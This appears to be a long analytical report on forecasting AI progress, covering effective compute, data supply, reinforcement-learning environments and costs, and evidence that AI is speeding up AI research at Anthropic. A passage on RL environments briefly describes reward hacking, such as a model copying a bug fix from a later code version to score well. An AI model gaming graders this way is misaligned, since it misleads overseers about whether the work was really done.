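Effective compute is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *T* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. In this model, doubling *A* has the same effect as doubling *T*, whatever the size of the training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where they treat capability as a function of *A* × *T*. They acknowledge that the assumption fails if Gundlach and colleagues are right.

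In that case *A* depends on *T* and on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains the same design with more compute every year. The design is a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because it is always twice as efficient as one.

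The 63% comes entirely from using more compute. If a forecaster included it in *A* and then assumed that compute would stop growing, they would predict progress that couldn't happen.

The sixfold estimate avoids this mistake because Ho and colleagues took *k* from Llama models, which are already transformers. It could still include newer gains that depend on scale. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time, but the same training works well on much larger models. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test for such effects.

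Slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because developers would gain less from methods that work best at large scale and would find it harder to discover new ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company that can run only small tests might also reject a method that would have worked well in a large run.

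### What this means for the time between generations

Suppose a new generation needs *G* times the effective compute of the last one. If training compute grows *c*-fold a year and algorithms improve *a*-fold, the interval in months is

*m* = 12 ln *G* / ln(*ca*)

The table uses *G* = 14.

| Yearly growth in compute (*c*) | Yearly gain from algorithms (*a*) | Months between generations |
|---|---|---|
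| 4-fold | 6-fold | 10 |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 13 |
| None (*c* = 1) | 6-fold | 18 |
| None (*c* = 1) | 3-fold | 29 |

Ending all growth in compute adds about 8 months to the interval between generations. If algorithmic progress then drops from sixfold to threefold a year, the interval grows by another 11 months. A compute slowdown could therefore delay new generations more by slowing algorithmic progress than through the loss of compute itself.

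The 14 is illustrative. It makes the first row match the ten months that a 12-point ECI gain has recently taken, but nobody has measured how much effective compute a generation needs. The *k* from Ho and colleagues implies that a 12-point gain takes about a 20-fold increase in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a steeper relationship between compute and capability, which implies about a sixfold increase.

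The last row assumes that algorithms improve sixfold a year now and slow down later. If they have been improving only threefold a year all along, the recent ten-month gains must have taken about 8 times the effective compute instead of 14. The next table adjusts *G* accordingly, so every row starts from ten months when compute grows fourfold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Months if compute growth falls to 2-fold | Months if compute stops growing |
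|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 14 | 23 |
| 6-fold | 13 | 18 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 16 |
| 20-fold | 12 | 15 |

Using a twentyfold estimate instead of a sixfold one changes the result by only about three months, even if compute stops growing. Whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without growth in compute matters more, and none of the estimates can settle that.

A breakthrough like the transformer can bring years of gains at once, but the formula assumes smooth progress. It also assumes that each increase in effective compute is as useful as the last. It leaves out inference compute, any help that AI systems give researchers, and the time a company spends on testing. It also doesn't account for the fact that a company can give a smaller improvement a new whole version number.

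## Training data, reinforcement learning and gains that may not repeat

AI may have improved quickly since late 2024 partly because of a boost that developers can use only once. Pretraining needs ever more text, and the supply is finite. Many recent gains came instead from reinforcement learning (RL) and from letting models reason for longer. Companies had spent so little on either that they could increase both many times over at little extra cost. Once these methods take up a large share of the budget, spending on them can grow only as fast as the budget does, so progress should slow.

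If progress slowed to its older rate, models would keep their gains, but each further step would take longer. A 12-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would take 17 or 24 months instead of about ten, based on Epoch AI's two estimates of the older rate.

### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), who later updated it with figures for 2024. The paper estimates that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, holds 510 trillion tokens of text, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Developers can use only 10 to 40% of that text without making their models noticeably worse, but training on the same text several times makes up for most of the loss, which leaves the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

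The largest training datasets of 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion tokens in 2028. The estimated range for that date is 2026 to 2032.

Developers may have needed less new text than this forecast assumed, because they moved compute from pretraining to RL, as OpenAI probably did for GPT-5. Pretraining the K2 Team's flagship used only about 4% of the estimated supply of text.

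Developers can also get more out of the text they have. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023, up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, but further passes soon added little. Developers can repeat text more if they use stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its data, or if they train several models and combine their predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses both methods and then distils the combined models into a smaller one.

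*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that getting the most from limited text by repeating it can take more training steps than a developer can complete before a deadline. The steps have to happen one after another, so adding chips doesn't fully solve the problem. The largest model in these experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

Another option is synthetic data, which is text written by a model. A developer can have a large model write new material from its knowledge, or have a small model rephrase existing web pages, for example as questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that companies have put substantial compute into rephrasing and that OpenAI presented synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5.

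*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, compared natural text, rephrased text and synthetic textbooks by training more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds natural text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on natural text, and training only on synthetic textbooks gave clearly worse results in many subjects.

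If frontier models benefit as much from the mixture, it would help them about as much as two years of dataset growth at the old rate. But a developer can make this gain only once. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output also tend to lose rarer kinds of material, a problem called model collapse. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) therefore argues that synthetic text must stay close to a human source. Synthetic data can help developers get more out of human text, but there is little evidence that it can replace human text.

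### Tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning requires tasks set in environments, such as a software project or a copy of a spreadsheet program, where the model can act and a grader scores the result. Developers can keep making new tasks, so the supply isn't fixed, unlike the stock of human text.

This work has grown quickly. In February 2026, the data company Scale AI said that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Estimates of spending vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with specialist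 suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, though the amount is growing fast.

The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That estimate covers all data services, and nobody has published a separate figure for reinforcement learning environments.

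Quality seems to be a bigger constraint than money. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to interviews Barber and Denain published in early 2026 with 18 people who build or use environments. Mechanize, a supplier, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so a bad task can waste more than its purchase price. OpenAI's projected research compute budget for 2026 was about $19 billion, far more than any reported spending on environments.

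The people interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the same code. Builders have to revise a grader many times to prevent this. Interviewees also said that finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work.

Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. If a model always fails or always succeeds at a task, its attempts give the algorithm nothing to compare. Developers therefore want the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, and may drop a task when the success rate reaches about 70%. This means they need a constant supply of harder tasks, which better models may help to make. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, published in November 2026, suggests that a developer could soon use GPT-6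 Astra to build some environments instead of buying them.

### Why reinforcement learning can't keep growing as fast

Early reasoning models needed little reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about $1 million on it for its R1 model, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*. OpenAI then used ten times as much compute to train o3 to reason as it had for o1, and released o3 only four months after o1.

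Such an increase is cheap only while RL is a small part of training. If RL uses *s* times as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10*s*) / (1 + *s*)

The table shows how long total compute takes to grow by that much at the recent fivefold rate, if pretraining stays the same size.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Growth in total compute | Months needed |
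|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1-fold | Less than 1 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8-fold | 4 |
| 100% | 10 times | 5.5-fold | 13 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 9.2-fold | 17 |

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted this slowdown in May 2025. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

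xAI may have reached that point within two months. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. There appear to be no public estimates of RL's share of training compute for 2026's flagship models, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table now applies to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

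In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues that extra reinforcement learning (RL) compute improves performance much less than extra inference compute does. He used OpenAI's published charts of o1's scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

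A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute produced about half the gain of a tenfold increase in inference compute. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's results for o3 fit this pattern, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from each of OpenAI's earlier hundredfold increases in pretraining compute. He thought that by late 2025 companies had already increased RL compute about a millionfold, which had at most doubled the total cost of training. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by roughly a million. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he expected one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute after GPT-5, and a month later he allowed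 for two.

The returns are poor partly because a model learns little from each attempt. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, but a task marked only as passed or failed gives at most one bit of information for the whole attempt, which can run to more than a million tokens. Ord makes this point in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

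Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data behind the 10,000-fold figure thin, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on OpenAI's charts and the original charts had no numbers on the compute axis. The missing numbers are a weaker objection, since Ord later found a version with relative numbers, which confirmed the 100-fold range.

Epoch AI's better objection is that RL methods improve. In one study, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer method as with an older one, GRPO. If frontier training methods improved as much over o1's, the 10,000-fold increase needed in RL compute would shrink to 100-fold. This is only an illustration, because the study used much less compute than o1 or o3. Better methods would make each increase in RL compute more valuable, but they wouldn't change how fast a company can afford to increase it.

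### Whether longer reasoning costs too much

Ord's other concern is the cost of running the models. He finds that most of the improvement from early reasoning models depended on longer reasoning. In one comparison of two Claude models, one used about 30 times as many tokens as the other. A company pays for training once, but it pays for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) used a METR chart to compare AI costs with human wages. It divided the cost of running a model on a task by the hours a person would need to do it. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time.

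Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. If that continued, METR's trend would increasingly show what AI can do regardless of price, and affordable AI would fall further behind that trend. Ord acknowledges that the correlation is weak, that he had few models to compare, and that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees that recent progress came mainly from unsustainable spending. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he points out that larger tasks also cost more when people do them. If a model can handle tasks twice as long at twice the cost, it is still as cheap relative to a person, and this kind of progress can continue. Costs become a problem only if they rise faster than the human cost of the same work.

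Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't involve such a rise. He excludes some results, such as the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more compute relative to human cost. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they don't show that he is right.

Ord's hourly cost is a suitable test because it already accounts for longer tasks. His results count somewhat against Greenblatt, but they are too uncertain to be conclusive. Hourly costs for many models by release date would be better evidence, and Ord lists this as future work.

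Epoch AI adds that after a capability first appears, its cost falls by very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a task that costs ten times too much becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months. High costs would therefore delay the use of a new capability by about one model generation. The delay would grow if each new capability started out more expensive relative to human work than the last. Epoch AI warns that measurements may overstate how fast costs are falling, because distilled models do better on benchmarks than in other work.

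### The record through late 2026

The slowdown Epoch AI thought possible by mid-2026 had not appeared in its index by August. Gains of 12 points were still taking 10 to 12 months. In November, METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities.

In February 2026, Ord forecast a later slowdown in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), expecting "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought companies could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. Together these increases would raise total training compute tenfold, which takes about 17 months at the recent rate. Companies would therefore reach that level in mid-2027, or earlier if they used computing power they already had.

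The results for 2026 are therefore evidence against an early slowdown, but they provide little evidence about Ord's prediction. Even a clear result in 2027 could be hard to interpret, because Ord expects compute scaling to matter about half as much as before and doesn't expect progress to stop. He also notes that METR's time horizons could keep rising because METR doesn't limit how much it spends on running a model.

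Renewed growth in pretraining may also have helped. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) credited the major gains of the preceding months to larger RL runs. ChinaTalk attributes all improvement within a generation to post-training. GPT-5.5 appears to be an exception, since Brockman said it had a new pretraining run. If companies also increase pretraining, RL can grow further before it dominates the cost of training.

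The success of RL can also support the opposite forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 improved on GPT-4o because of a new method, without much more training compute. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that gains made largely without bigger training runs suggest that other clever methods remain to be found. Ord agrees that a new method could take over when the gains from RL run out, but he doesn't think we can count on it arriving in time. A single success is weak evidence about how often such methods appear.

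### Work that can't be checked automatically

Even if RL keeps improving models, the gains may stay concentrated in tasks that a computer can grade. Ord thinks benchmarks represent overall ability less well than they did before reasoning models, because companies now train heavily on the skills that are easiest to check. This could also be why Epoch AI found no speed-up in progress on the coding benchmark WeirdML.

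Some tasks are hard to train with RL even when a computer can check the result. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel asks why AI had improved so slowly at using ordinary websites and software. A computer can easily check whether an agent ordered the right product, but RL also requires thousands of attempts from the same starting point. Amazon won't let thousands of agents practise on its checkout page, so developers have to build copies of such sites, which takes a lot of work.

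Copies don't help with every task. A person who starts a company or runs an election campaign may wait months or years for the result, and nobody can replay the same situation a thousand times with small changes. AI companies are betting that training on enough repeatable tasks will produce general skills that also work in these situations.

The evidence on whether gains from RL carry over to new tasks is mixed. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that some skills carry over but there are "fundamental limitations". One builder of environments told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics transfers less well than other kinds. Beren Millidge, who runs technology at the AI company Zyphra, says RL gains already carry over to new tasks. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he considers it possible but unlikely that models will excel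 only at what developers put into benchmarks and environments.

Developers can also extend RL to tasks that have no single right answer. ChinaTalk reports that data companies hire consultants and designers to write marking guides for slide decks, and that the model practises in a copy of PowerPoint. The results depend on how well the guides describe good work. Models still seem to fall well short on such tasks, given that METR found none of the models' designs for AI evaluations useful.

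If skills carry over poorly between fields, companies will have to build training tasks for one field after another. New models could still arrive every ten months, but each would improve mainly in the fields its developer had chosen. Rane already sees models diverging, as some developers concentrate on coding and others on business software or consumers.

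## AI systems speeding up AI research

Shortages of computing power, data and training tasks could slow AI progress, but AI could also speed it up. If better models help researchers find better training methods, those methods can produce models that help even more. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report, so outsiders can't check that conclusion properly.

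### Why faster coding has a limit

AI now writes much of the code at AI companies, but coding is only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and the other four choosing experiments and interpreting results. Even if AI made coding instant, the same work would still take four hours, so faster coding alone could at most double the researcher's output.

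More generally, if coding takes up a share *s* of the work and becomes *f* times as fast, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*f*)

| Speed of coding | Output if coding is half the work | Output if coding is three-quarters of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 8 times as fast | 1.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Instant | 2-fold | 4-fold |

To get past the limit, AI has to help with the other work too, and the evidence that it can is mixed. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025, Cunningham and colleagues report. But when models designed AI evaluations for METR later that year, METR found no use for them.

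Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but the company got no more chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. Economists' attempts to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute were inconclusive.

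The algorithms can impose a similar limit. Suppose training has two parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement saves only 4.5 units more. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back. Some parts also have a maximum possible efficiency. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

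### A faster pace or a rising pace

AI could speed up progress once or keep speeding it up. If it doubled the pace once, each 12-point gain on the ECI would take 5 months instead of 10 from then on. If it kept raising the pace, each gain would take less time than the one before, for example 10 months, then 8, then 6.4, then 5.1.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for a pace that keeps rising even if a company adds no staff or compute. They state the condition for it in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic progress keeps speeding up if

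*e* + *hq* > 1

Here *e* is the effect of algorithms' current efficiency on how much researchers improve that efficiency each year. The feedback from AI is *hq*, where *q* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability and *h* is the effect of AI capability on that yearly improvement.

The threshold is 1 because growth compounds. If efficiency is 100 and rises by 10 a year, it is growing at 10%. At 200, it has to rise by 20 a year to keep growing at 10%. If the yearly increase doubles when efficiency doubles, the sum is 1 and the growth rate stays the same. The rate rises if the increase more than doubles and falls if it less than doubles.

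In most industries *e* is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first and then need more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. AI that helps with research could offset this.

Hardly any data exist on the size of *h*, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large the benefit from better models would have to be to replace growth in staff and compute. They assume that research effort, which combines the two, has tripled each year while algorithms improved threefold. By their figures, a threefold improvement in algorithms adds about 7 ECI points, so companies have had to triple their effort for every 7 points. If companies stopped adding staff and compute, each one-point gain would have to make research about 15% more productive to replace that growth.

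The productivity gains reported so far fall short of that. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain.

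The threshold is also rough. If research effort had only doubled each year, the threshold would be about 10%, close to the 9% estimate. The benefit from each extra point has probably also been growing, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their calculation leaves out a slower feedback through money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 shows this already happening. This feedback could push the total over the threshold even if AI's help with research were too weak to do so alone, but new data centres take years to build.

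An acceleration could also be limited to certain kinds of work. AI may become very good at improving algorithms whose results a computer can check, without becoming much better at the work most customers need. Benchmark scores would then rise faster and faster without a similar acceleration in economic effects.

### What companies and their staff report

Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

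Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon study, thinks the figure is still very informative. Kwa (2026) estimates researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total useful output. He finds that if new code is as good and as concise as old code, the uplift from coding agents is above 2 in every standard economic model he tried.

This is consistent with the limit on faster coding, because Kwa starts from the amount of code rather than the speed of writing it. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, eight times as much code would mean eight times as many projects. If 1% more code instead yields only 0.5% more research, eight times as much code would yield √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If half of that code were padding, the multiple would fall to 2, so the result depends heavily on the assumed quality of the code. Kwa notes that others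 at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

Surveys give widely varying estimates of how much AI raises productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 put their productivity gain at 1.4- to 2-fold, compared with the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Earlier METR research had found that people are poor judges of their own productivity gains. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

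In another survey, only one of 18 Anthropic researchers thought that Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Todd concluded that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain how much better Mythos was than earlier models.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though its own models made the ratings. If the work Claude leads took no human time, researchers could spend all their time on the remaining 74% and get about 1.35 times as much done. For AI to double their output, it would also have to help a great deal with the work people still lead.

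The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, according to a company statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, so it must have started below 1%. The increase shows that OpenAI's researchers find the agents worth a growing share of scarce compute, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research has become.

OpenAI's agents still need human help with more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. If benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work as much as Naam claims in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, AI speeds up AI research less than one would expect from its scores.

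But an agent that often fails can still save time. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, an agent succeeds at it half the time, and checking the result takes half an hour. If the person redoes the failed tasks, they spend an average of two and a half hours per task, so their output rises 1.6-fold. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so his argument is only weak evidence about whether Anthropic has sped up.

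### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access to Anthropic's data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

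METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, that year's progress would have taken about two years.

Considering all the evidence, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Before the assessment, METR had thought a large speed-up unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute. A speed-up would therefore probably require a large increase in some other input.

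Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. The company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of those models, which the report calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

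METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold. Employees told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom does research on its own, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

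In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model in October estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

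Even if the polls were accurate, they wouldn't show a self-sustaining acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user's redrawing of METR's graph, shows a recent trend of 29 points a year. At that rate, if reported productivity doubled in four months, each point made staff about 7% more productive, roughly half the gain that Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires. The comparison is rough because a point on Anthropic's index doesn't correspond exactly to a point on the ECI.

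METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further. But METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of information from METR, and the interviews excluded some sensitive topics.

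Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm Anthropic's business and help other companies speed up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

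Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it could have benefited from appearing to improve quickly. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August, and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This makes it less likely that Anthropic was exaggerating.

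The evidence that METR did see was also inconclusive. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the METR team disagreed about it. Most of those who worked on the project came to believe that the speed-up was about twofold.

The published figure of 1.9 also depends on how METR analyses the scores, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case its earlier progress was faster than measured and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If other companies' scores make their models look better than they are, Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide.

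Part of the gain may also have been a one-time jump in scores with the first Claude Mythos model, which belongs to a larger and more expensive line than Claude Opus. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits the data well. A jump alone does not fit well once the unreleased models are included, so Anthropic's progress has probably sped up even if there was a jump, but to less than 1.9 times the old pace.

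AECI consists largely of tasks that are easy to check, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the results may not apply to more complex real-world work. METR lists this limitation among the reasons it might have overestimated the speed-up, along with Anthropic's unusually slow early progress and causes other than AI. METR might also have underestimated the speed-up, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

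### How much help a doubling would require

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra calculates how much more productive in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Capability grows because of both compute and algorithms, and AI is speeding up only the progress in algorithms. Ho and colleagues' estimates suggest that algorithms contributed about 7 of the 13 ECI points gained each year, and compute the other 6. For the total to reach 26 points a year without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to contribute 20, almost three times as many as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

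Better algorithms require both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' output. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, AI would have to multiply that output by 4 to 9.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company's human staff doesn't grow any faster, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that the uplift must by now be about tenfold, though she considers much higher or lower figures plausible.

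The same reasoning can turn estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers' work into estimates of the time between releases. In the table, a 12-point gain takes ten months without help from AI. The table doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find, so the real gains would be smaller.

| Researcher uplift | Source | Pace of all capability progress | Months for 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Kwa's lower bound | 1.2-fold | 8 |
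| 4-fold | Anthropic's engineers on Claude | 1.5-fold | 6.5 |
| 12-fold | Anthropic's October polls | 2.3-fold | 4 |

Cotra points out that the 12-fold uplift staff reported in polls matches her estimate surprisingly well. The match isn't strong evidence for either figure, because the polls are unreliable and her estimate depends on a very simple model. If researchers can't make up for missing compute as easily as the model assumes, a 12-fold uplift would speed up progress much less than the model predicts.

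Anthropic's safety rules also set a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress: progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, because the measured speed-up is 1.9, just below two, and the estimate that includes other companies' models is well below two.

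### Why the public record can look steady

Growth in the best public ECI score had not clearly sped up by August 2026, even though METR's data suggest that Anthropic's models began to improve much faster in late 2025. Both can be true because a company that is behind can improve faster without setting new records.

Suppose OpenAI has the best public model and gains 14 points a year, while Anthropic is 6 points behind and speeds up to 28 points a year. Anthropic catches up after about five months. The best public score keeps rising at 14 points a year until then, and should rise at 28 afterwards.

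If a company releases each model four months after finishing it, the public sees a speed-up a further four months late. METR's data included models Anthropic had not yet released, so METR could see the change sooner than Epoch AI, which relied on public scores.

These explanations can account for a steady rise in the best public score only for a while. Anthropic had caught up by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had almost the same score. If Anthropic keeps improving twice as fast as it used to and doesn't wait longer to release its models, the best public score should start to rise faster too. If confirmed, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fit this prediction, but it is only one result.

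In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the speed-up. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Since OpenAI led at first and Anthropic caught up later, the field as a whole sped up only once. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

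METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI only after that, and Anthropic redacted the reasons.

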